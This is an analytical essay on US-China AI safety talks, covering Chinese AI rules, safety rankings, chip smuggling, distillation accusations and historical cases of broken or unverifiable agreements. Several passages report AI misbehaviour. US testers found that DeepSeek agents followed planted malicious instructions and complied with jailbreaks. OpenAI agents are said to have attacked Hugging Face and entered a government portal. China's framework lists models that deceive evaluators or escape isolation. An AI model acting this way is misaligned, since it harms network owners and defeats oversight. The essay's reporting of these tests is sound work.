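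Liu's demand that US companies take the lead in disclosing risks is the part of his article most likely to annoy Americans. He argues that most of the leading American models are closed, so outsiders can't download them, whereas many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He has a point, since the country with the most capable systems is likely to meet new dangers first, and researchers anywhere can test a model whose weights are public. But outsiders can't learn from the weights what a developer tested before release or what went wrong during training. The leading American companies generally publish more on those matters than their Chinese competitors, so they already do part of what Liu asks.

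The demand resembles China's position on nuclear weapons, which is that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Liu appears to be the same CICIR researcher featured in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. In that piece, Chinese scholars worry that if Washington won't accept China's ability to retaliate, it may be considering a first strike. On this view, openness is dangerous for the weaker side until the stronger side has shown restraint.

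Liu's proposal is not official, but CICIR's connection to the security ministry makes it more interesting. He is unlikely to have published something his superiors strongly opposed, and he may have been testing American reactions for them. Earlier in September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". Chen's interest in military AI and Liu's interest in avoiding accidents can both be sincere, but readers in Washington will notice that both come from the same part of the Chinese state.

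### What Beijing demands of its own companies

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does in several areas. After a security assessment, companies must register generative AI services offered to the public with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator. They must also label AI-generated content. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng Youde (2026) suggests that Americans could learn from this experience, and that China could learn from American work on testing and controlling frontier models.

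The assessment mainly tests what a model will say to the public, which shows what the regulator cares about most. The national standard calls for developers to maintain at least 2,000 test questions, plus a further set of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of that second set. Many of the dangers the questions must cover are political or social, with incitement to overthrow the socialist system among the first, though terrorism is also included. The standard is a poor guide to whether an AI agent would deceive its operators or break out of a test environment.

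The 2026 rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, have a similar domestic purpose. They took effect on 15 July, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the date approached. Beijing can therefore make its largest technology companies give up products when it considers the harm serious enough. This weakens the common excuse that China lacks binding rules on loss of control over AI because its government cannot impose them.

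China's main document on the dangers discussed in the AI Dialogue is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the first version, from 2024, as giving substantial attention to frontier risks. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, warned that AI could make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop and could replicate itself beyond human control. It also acknowledged that open models, on which much of China's industry depends, make it easier for misuse to spread.

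China has since issued version 3.0 of the framework. According to Zheng, its list of risks includes models that obtain resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or escape isolation. Several of these happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The framework grades risk by a system's intelligence, the setting in which it is used and the scale of its use, which makes Liu's graded response look less like a personal idea. The first two versions were guidance without penalties, and Zheng describes the third as advocating measures. A company that ignores the advice on escaping models therefore faces a much smaller legal risk than one whose chatbot mishandles a political question.

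The institutions follow the same pattern. In February 2025, several of China's leading research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that serves as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins to a group of experts who appear genuinely worried about advanced AI, but found that safety still comes second to economic growth in Chinese policy. CnAISDA mostly represents China in international discussions and plays a much smaller role in testing Chinese models.

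One government research institute, CAICT, seems to have narrowed its published safety testing. Its benchmark once covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The newsletter ChinAI noticed that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as facts, with rates above 10% for all fifteen models. CAICT may still run the other tests privately, but unpublished results can't reassure foreign governments.

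### How Chinese models and developers perform

Chinese laboratories publish serious work on frontier risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab reported tests of 18 large language models, Chinese and foreign, in seven areas of risk. It rated the results green, yellow or red, with red meaning unacceptable danger, and rated no model red. Most models were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for most of them on biological and chemical risks. So a Chinese institution used something like Liu's graded approach more than a year before he proposed it to the Americans.

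Individual companies are less consistent. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation with its September 2025 Nature article on the R1 model. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to an OpenAI model from May 2024, and better with an external filter. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could trick the model into producing dangerous material, such as instructions for making explosives. Because anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter, the moderate rating matters more for judging the risk of misuse.

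The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, reached far harsher findings the same month. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, it gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In simulations, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole login details. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to defeat a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

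CAISI belongs to the same department that restricts chip sales to China, and the department promoted the results as a reason to avoid Chinese AI. That makes it worth having other laboratories repeat the tests, which they can do because the weights are public, but it doesn't justify ignoring a gap between 94% and 8%. However, the models are now more than a year old, and the tests measured resistance to misuse and hijacking, so the results are little help in judging whether Chinese systems are more likely than American ones to escape human control.

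The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, independent experts scored eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Three American-owned developers received the highest grades, with C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and C for Google DeepMind. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai received D, the same grade as the American companies Meta and xAI, and Alibaba received D−. The index therefore doesn't show that American developers are consistently more careful than Chinese ones. It also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests privately will score badly.

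Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in the organization's own tests of frontier models for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. Regulators can write a rule about dangerous answers and check the answers, but nobody yet has an equally good test for whether a capable agent will obey when it has a chance not to.

Company leaders may be starting to take safety more seriously. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's security centre, wrote in Foreign Policy that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie had begun to speak publicly about AGI, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment. The centre's translation of Xiao's article presents this as part of a growing consensus with American laboratories. But Chinese companies had already made formal safety commitments in December 2024, a year before the grades above.

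### Four explanations for the offers

The most favourable explanation is that Chinese leaders are worried about accidents, and they have heard from people who are. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that humans could lose control of self-improving systems, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the Shanghai conference reported. A report prepared for a CAC-organised conference mentions risks to strategic stability "and even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

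Some of this discussion is in Chinese and meant for Chinese readers, so it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe would take global cooperation. He also said it was better to slow down a little than to rush into disaster. An English version in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried a notice that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. Publication shows that the party tolerates this argument and perhaps wants people to hear it, but no Chinese law yet requires anyone to slow down.

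In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, American experts who travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control of AI concluded that the two countries had common cause. After interviewing Concordia AI's chief executive, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an American podcast, doubted that China was racing recklessly towards superintelligence. But the experts and the host were talking mostly to people who work on safety. Such people have some influence on Chinese policy, but they may not represent Beijing's views any more than American safety researchers represent Washington's.

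A second explanation is that Beijing wants access to advanced chips. Its delegation raised chip restrictions at Geneva in 2024, and Li Yan's conditions for healthy competition include an end to attempts to cut off a rival's supplies. But the negotiators in New York reportedly didn't discuss chip controls, and Liu wants cooperation on risk to continue even if technological competition gets worse. Chinese companies are also finding ways to work with less computing power, which is the theme of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Beijing has at times discouraged them from buying American chips. Fudan University researchers see Washington's case-by-case approval of chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and holding China back. If Chinese officials agree, they may see little hope of trading safety promises for chips.

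Chinese leaders might instead hope to slow the United States down. The leading country would reach any agreed limit on training first, and would have the most to reveal if its companies had to disclose first. The state broadcaster CCTV News has also covered American failures, including an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health portal and a US military intelligence system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material and nearly caused a boarding. Both stories are legitimate news, but they help present AI danger as an American problem.

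This explanation doesn't fit the Chinese debate very well, because there is little sign of a campaign for a halt. Zheng writes that misbehaviour in tests cannot justify suspending all AI research, and he wants regulators to count the benefits lost through excessive caution. A government whose main aim was to stop the Americans would have reason to encourage a stronger argument for a halt. Chinese officials may still welcome an American slowdown as a side effect.

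The fourth possibility is that safety proposals help China win influence over other countries. Beijing offers developing countries help with AI and a place in new institutions, and it presents itself as the defender of a wider United Nations role. Dong Ting, another researcher at the Tsinghua centre, argues that the definition of AI risk has become an area of international competition, in which states and companies promote accounts that suit their interests. Dong Ting's *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025) treats this rivalry as a useful way to learn about an uncertain technology, and applies the point to everyone, including China. Influence is probably the best explanation for the proposed organisation and the fund, but it explains much less about a private warning line with Washington, which would give China few opportunities to impress other countries.

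Chinese analysts also question American motives. Zheng finds it "very odd" that American AI companies warn of disaster while continuing to race, and he doesn't rule out that they use safety to strengthen their commercial position. From the American side, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) similarly criticises companies for blaming China for a race in which the fiercest pressure comes from one another. Trump gave Chinese sceptics more reason for doubt two days after the White House meeting, when he said that the United States did not want to integrate its AI work with China's and wished to keep its advantage.

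The four motives can coexist, and different Chinese officials may hold different ones. The available evidence on China's proposals about incidents best fits concern about misuse and accidents, while the evidence on its proposals about global institutions best fits a desire for influence. The following observations would help to tell the motives apart.

| Main motive | If Washington keeps its chip controls | If Washington offers a private technical exchange | Inside China |
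|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about accidents | Talks on incidents continue | Beijing sends engineers and brings its own findings | Binding tests for loss of control |
| Access to chips | Talks stall, or the chip demand returns | Beijing asks for export controls on the agenda | Little change in safety rules |
| Slowing the United States | Beijing presses for limits on training | Beijing wants American disclosures and offers few | Chinese laboratories escape equivalent limits |
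| Influence abroad | Beijing puts more effort into the UN and developing countries | Beijing shows little interest in unpublished work | Prominent frameworks with light enforcement |

The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, so the test in the first column is already under way. If the November exchange did not take place, the tightening could be the reason, which would support the second explanation, but a scheduling problem would produce the same silence. Outsiders should learn more from whether the talks resume in the new year without a bargain over chips.

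Western specialists disagree about how much the talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be nearly the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he still sees value in talks as a way to understand risks and build confidence. Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to centre on loss of control over AI despite the lack of trust. The positions overlap, since both McGuire and the think tank can support an exchange that doesn't depend on Beijing's good intentions.

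### Which Chinese measures would be convincing?

Most of China's offers fall well short of costly signals. Xi's speeches and the global plans involved almost no sacrifice, and even the safety framework does not require a company to give up a profitable model. The rules on human-like services did impose costs, but to protect Chinese users, so they show that the state can enforce safety rules, but not that it would do so to protect foreigners.

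Restrictions on open models would be harder to interpret. Chinese developers gain users and influence abroad by giving their models away, so a government that limited this for safety's sake would be giving up some of that advantage. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to Xi's Shanghai speech, points out that any limits on foreign access could come from fear of losing technology. To judge the motive, American officials could look at which models Beijing restricts and for whom. A rule that withheld models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities from Chinese and foreign users alike would suggest concern about safety, while one that excluded only foreigners would suggest protection of know-how.

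A binding duty to test frontier models for loss of control before release would be more persuasive, provided the government published the results and had delayed a leading Chinese model at least once. Such a delay would set China back somewhat in a race it cares about. The testing duty would also address a practical problem raised by Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who told VOA that neither government can warn the other reliably until its own companies have to report serious incidents. Either government could write such a reporting rule without waiting for the other.

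The smallest convincing step for China might be to report one of its own failures through the incident channel. A government interested only in publicity would be reluctant to send a prompt, accurate warning that a Chinese model had reached a foreign network, because the warning would embarrass a Chinese company and give the Americans useful information about the model's abilities.

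## What can go wrong if either side trusts too easily?

Some governments lie about their failures for years. A state that takes such a government's word may find that its rival has cheated in secret. It may give up something it can't get back, such as advanced chips, in return for a promise it can't check. It may lose time or technical knowledge during the talks, or neglect its own defences because it feels safer than it is. In the worst example of secret cheating, a government broke a treaty it had helped to set up.

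### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened it for signature in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. President Richard Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

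In 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that became the core of the largest biological weapons programme in history, with 30,000 to 40,000 employees, five major research institutes and a network of factories. Its scientists worked on diseases such as anthrax, tularemia and Marburg, and engineered bacteria to resist several antibiotics. One site near Moscow had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys high. Ken Alibek, who ran a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later became Biopreparat's second-in-command, said his factory could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

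The disguise worked because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons. Some production lines sat idle in reserve for wartime, so satellite photos would have shown little that a legitimate factory didn't also have. Employees learned cover stories, and many knew only their own part of the work.

The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. The US government raised the outbreak publicly in 1980 but couldn't prove its suspicions. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found the meat explanation plausible for several years. After the Soviet collapse, he led the team that disproved it by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the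 city downwind of the laboratory.

Proof of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. He revealed that the programme was about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. The American and British governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and he agreed to visits. Their experts toured four sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials had used the months of negotiation to remove or disguise the evidence.

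Alibek helped organise that deception. He had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their disused facilities in December 1991. He defected the following year and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. A further agreement on visits broke down in the mid-1990s, and foreign inspectors have never entered the Russian military's own biological laboratories.

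A convincing signal on one subject is poor evidence about another. Kydd's example of a convincing signal is Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would withdraw tank divisions. Gorbachev was probably sincere about not invading Western Europe, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was still running, and Western governments could learn nothing about it from the withdrawal.

The United States lost less than it might have, because it had given up its biological weapons for its own reasons and still had nuclear ones. Its defences may have suffered, though. After the world eradicated smallpox, governments stopped vaccinating and let their vaccine stocks run down, while the Soviet military, according to Alibek, kept tonnes of the virus as a weapon. Governments relaxed mainly because smallpox had been eradicated, but trust in the convention probably made it easier.

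### How far AI resembles biology

Dangerous AI work could be easy to hide for the same reason Biopreparat was, because the same facilities can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. A data centre that trains a model to write software can also train one to attack power grids, and satellite images would not show the difference. The results of a developer's safety tests are computer files that only a few employees may have seen. A promise not to build certain capabilities would therefore be about as hard to check as compliance with the convention was.

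A promise to limit the largest training runs would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons. Such runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Companies also release many of their models, so foreigners can test them, and AI researchers change jobs and talk to each other far more freely than Soviet weapons scientists did. These advantages help only if evidence of cheating arrives in time, and with AI, a delay of seventeen years would be far too long.

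Neither government has yet been asked in the AI Dialogue to give up a weapon, so the parallel fits a future agreement on restraint better than the present talks. But the Sverdlovsk accident is close to the kind of event the incident channel is meant to handle. Soviet officials lied about the accident because the truth would have exposed forbidden work. Either government might be willing to report that a private company's agents had escaped, but it would have much the same reason to lie if the agents belonged to a secret military project.

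### China's purchases under the Phase One deal

A government can also visibly fall short of a promise. In January 2020, the first Trump administration and China signed the Phase One trade deal, in which China promised to increase its purchases of American goods and services by at least $200 billion over two years, compared with 2017 levels. Cattle Range's *China bought none of the $200 billion it promised from the U.S* (2022) lists targets of at least $227.9 billion for 2020 and $274.5 billion for 2021, for a total of $502.4 billion.

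China bought $288.8 billion of US exports, more than $213 billion less than it had promised, according to Peterson Institute for International Economics figures in The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). That was 57% of the promised total. Two years of purchases at the 2017 rate would have come to about $302 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion it had pledged.

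The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Chinese tourists and students stopped travelling, which hurt American exports of services. Chad Bown, the economist who compiled the figures, concluded in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) that governments shouldn't make deals they can't fulfil when something unforeseen happens, in this case a pandemic and a recession. The deal called for consultations if an unforeseeable event delayed either side.

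However, ABC17 News' *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump* reports that China was never on track to meet those targets. China's total goods imports rose by about 30% in dollar terms in 2021, so a general collapse in demand can't explain that year's shortfall. The trade war may explain more. Most of Trump's tariffs stayed in force, and Bown calculated that American exports to China would probably have been 19% higher without the trade war and the deal, according to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*.

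The targets were probably unrealistic from the start, so the figures are weak evidence of bad faith, but they do suggest that a Chinese signature doesn't guarantee results. Anyone could follow the purchases in the trade statistics, so the problem wasn't a lack of verification. The United States saw the shortfall coming and had no effective response. It had kept most of its tariffs, however, so it hadn't given up much in exchange for the promise.

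A concession on chips would be more dangerous than one on tariffs, because American officials can restore a tariff within weeks but can't recall chips already running in a Chinese data centre. In the earlier table of payoffs, an 80% chance of catching a cheat reduced the trust the United States needed to about 0.29, assuming it could then race for a payoff of 2. If the rival keeps the chips, racing late might be worth only 1. The trust needed would then be (2 − d)/(3 − d), where d is the chance of catching a cheat, or about 0.55 when d is 0.8. If China's promise in exchange for the chips concerned work inside a laboratory, d would be much lower and the trust needed higher still.

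### Chip smuggling

On 1 October 2026, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. The Department of Justice announced three charges over servers he had allegedly sent to China in breach of export controls (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

Prosecutors say that Lui shipped the servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers, and that the Chinese government was among the buyers. They cite bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order is for 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips, at a total of about $7.6 million. A packing list shows the servers going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian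 official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes an earlier case involving far more hardware, in which prosecutors charged three people at Super Micro, an American server maker, over at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors accuse them of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. One of them, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine more people in September over exports of newer Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

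Even if prosecutors prove everything, China will not have broken a promise, because it never agreed to the American controls. It generally responds that they have only strengthened its own AI industry. American officials may reasonably distrust a government that buys smuggled goods, but the cases matter more as evidence that verification could fail. An agreement to limit computing power would depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are, and someone has allegedly already deceived an inspector.

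Before the newest American rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On that estimate, an inspector with a complete list of the chips China had legally installed at home would have missed nearly two fifths of its advanced computing power.

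### Copying American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. American developers object when a Chinese competitor uses it to copy their models without permission, because the competitor avoids much of the time and money that went into the original.

The most detailed public accusation from a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to the Chinese developer MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access through resellers. Its investigators compared internet addresses and technical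 records and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's account is specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls, and in the same post it uses distillation to argue for those controls. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

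The US government soon made similar accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying. He also argued that their gains might not last as American companies got better at detecting the copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, just over two weeks before Xi's visit, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

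The agencies wrote that this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, this means that the government likely knew about it, not that it directed it. The warning also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out until the second half of that year. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but the mistake makes the warning less convincing, even though it doesn't refute the rest.

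China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an American monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of using Chinese material to train their models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation.

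The charge of a double standard has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk has admitted in court that his company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on copyrighted work. But the ministry's defence of distillation in general doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

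The dispute gives American negotiators in the AI Dialogue reason to ask whether Beijing would police its own companies. If Chinese officials knew about the accounts and did nothing, they seem less likely to enforce a safety rule that mainly protects foreigners. If they didn't know, they understand their own laboratories poorly and may be slow to learn of a dangerous accident. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, which would make the copying a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

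The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects carries some risk, because a good test can help a developer improve a model. But the accusations suggest that this risk is relatively small, since a company that can ask Claude millions of questions will probably learn far more from the answers than from a diplomatic meeting.

### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

Chinese officials have good reason to wonder how long an American promise will last. Barack Obama and Xi announced together in September 2016 that their countries were joining the Paris climate agreement. Trump announced the following June that the United States would leave. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025.

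China was also a party to the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Trump abandoned it in 2018, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept within the limits. Neither the Paris agreement nor the Iran deal went to the Senate for approval as a treaty, but Senate approval does not guarantee that a later president will stay in an agreement. In 2002, George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the Senate had approved.

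American AI policy has been just as changeable. After the 2024 Geneva talks, Geopolitechs wrote that the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence in American regulation, because Congress had passed no AI law and Biden's executive order might not survive the election. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

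Washington has also imposed new restrictions soon after reaching understandings with Beijing. It widened its export controls within weeks of two rounds of trade talks in 2025, and its latest chip rules came just before the Shenzhen summit. China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated what the two leaders had agreed. American officials defend such rules as a matter of national security, separate from the trade truce, but a Chinese negotiator could easily see that distinction as an excuse.

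Beijing responded cautiously. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said in a Hindustan Times article that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while keeping its options open. The ministry then extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 10 January. The short extension is a sensible way to treat a partner of doubtful reliability, because China kept its side of the bargain and can still reverse the decision if Washington goes further.

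American withdrawals, unlike the Soviet deception, happen in public. China can respond by ceasing to comply too, whereas a country that doesn't know the other side is cheating goes on restraining itself. China would still lose whatever it couldn't take back. If it had let American inspectors study its largest data centres, for example, they would keep what they had learned even after a new president withdrew from the agreement.

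### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics have a strong argument that a promise without verification would bind the United States more tightly than China, even if not every Chinese proposal is a trick. The Chinese Communist Party controls the press and the courts, so it can hide a violation more easily than an American government, which has to worry about Congress, journalists and employees who might leak. Sceptics can also cite the 2015 accord against commercial hacking, which American officials say China later broke.

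China's use of existing crisis lines is another reason for doubt. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the line between the defence ministries unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and during the balloon incident of 2023. American officials who relied on these lines would have had to manage each crisis without them. Even when relations are good, setting up a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, too long a delay to help against an AI agent spreading through a network.

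Chris McGuire objects that China believes it can still catch up in the AI race. If he is right, China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place, and the United States has little reason to accept limits that would cost it the lead. Trump told reporters in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", according to CBS News.

McGuire's view that the September result may be close to the most the relationship can support has held up fairly well. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), but Trump said they hadn't gone into a specific definition of superintelligence. The understanding about keeping humans in military decisions goes somewhat beyond the September result. No publicly reported commitment limits how either country develops its models.

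Semafor found that opinion in Washington doesn't follow party lines. Some critics think a dialogue could backfire, while Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to a channel but wanted to see the details. Singer and colleagues supported putting AI on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing, though they called scepticism about an official dialogue appropriate. They expected Chinese models to soon match the best American ones at hacking, so waiting for a friendlier relationship is also risky.

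Some former officials defend the talks on grounds that require almost no trust. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that a dialogue would help American security even if it produced nothing else. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going", including what the Chinese are doing well, where they are failing and what their vulnerabilities are.

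Chu's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that talks can only benefit China. American officials who know which accidents worry Chinese engineers are better placed to judge whether a later warning is genuine. But her argument gives the Chinese less reason to be frank than it gives Americans to attend, because she also spoke of learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read her remarks in the South China Morning Post. If they conclude that the dialogue is an intelligence operation, they will send people who know little and instruct them to hold some of that back.

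In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. China cancelled those meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the two militaries resumed them in 2024. That record gives some support to both the sceptics and Godek and Elmgren, since the talks stopped when tension was high but later resumed.

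### Which dangers come from talking

A government can secretly violate an agreement, as the Soviet Union did, only after making one. The violation does the most harm if the honest side has disarmed with no way to check compliance. Similarly, the United States can give up chips for unverifiable promises only if it decides to license the chips, and American officials can attend any number of meetings without making that decision.

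Talks alone can leak technical knowledge. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the incident channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree beforehand on what their engineers may discuss. For example, an engineer can explain how a laboratory detects an agent leaving its test environment without sharing the test or an unreleased model's results.

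A side loses time by talking only if it holds back while the talks continue. Trump has refused to slow American development or loosen the newest chip rules for the sake of the talks, so the United States has given up very little so far.

False reassurance is harder to prevent because officials don't decide to be complacent. An American hospital needs the same protection against a runaway AI agent whether or not Washington has a direct line to Beijing. The people responsible for such defences should plan as if Beijing won't answer a call, and their Chinese counterparts as if the next American president will disconnect the line.

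## What is lost by treating AI as a zero-sum contest?

A government that refuses every agreement can't be cheated on one, but it also loses the agreements that would have made it safer. Zero-sum framing makes refusal look sensible because it treats every gain for one side as an equal loss for the other. This framing fits some parts of AI fairly well, but it does damage when applied to the rest.

### The case for winning

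President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins SI, his name for AI, wins. According to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, he also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology and said the United States led China "by a lot". Later that month, at the White House, he said the race would have a winner and a loser and doubted that anyone could come second, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets.

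There is a serious argument for treating AI as a zero-sum contest. With most inventions, the country that comes second gets nearly the same benefits a few years later. That may change once AI systems can do most of the research that improves AI. The first country to have such systems would progress faster than its rivals, and a lead of a few months could widen until no rival could catch up.

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, how such a lead would turn into national power. He said that a large number of very intelligent systems, able to control anything virtual, would be a source of power in many ways. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes an essay in which he warned that China might take a commanding lead "not just for AI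 but for everything".

Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at Geneva in 2024 and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that anything useful Chinese technology companies build will reach the Chinese armed forces. His reason is that these companies stopped resisting the security services after the government's treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

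Anyone who accepts this whole argument has good reason to want the United States to be first, but parts of it are doubtful. Nobody knows whether automated research would widen a lead or soon run short of chips and electricity. James Fearon points out that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, which weakens the idea of total victory. But even if every step is right, the contest isn't zero-sum, because the winner might lose control of its system, and both countries would then suffer.

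### What the two countries are competing for
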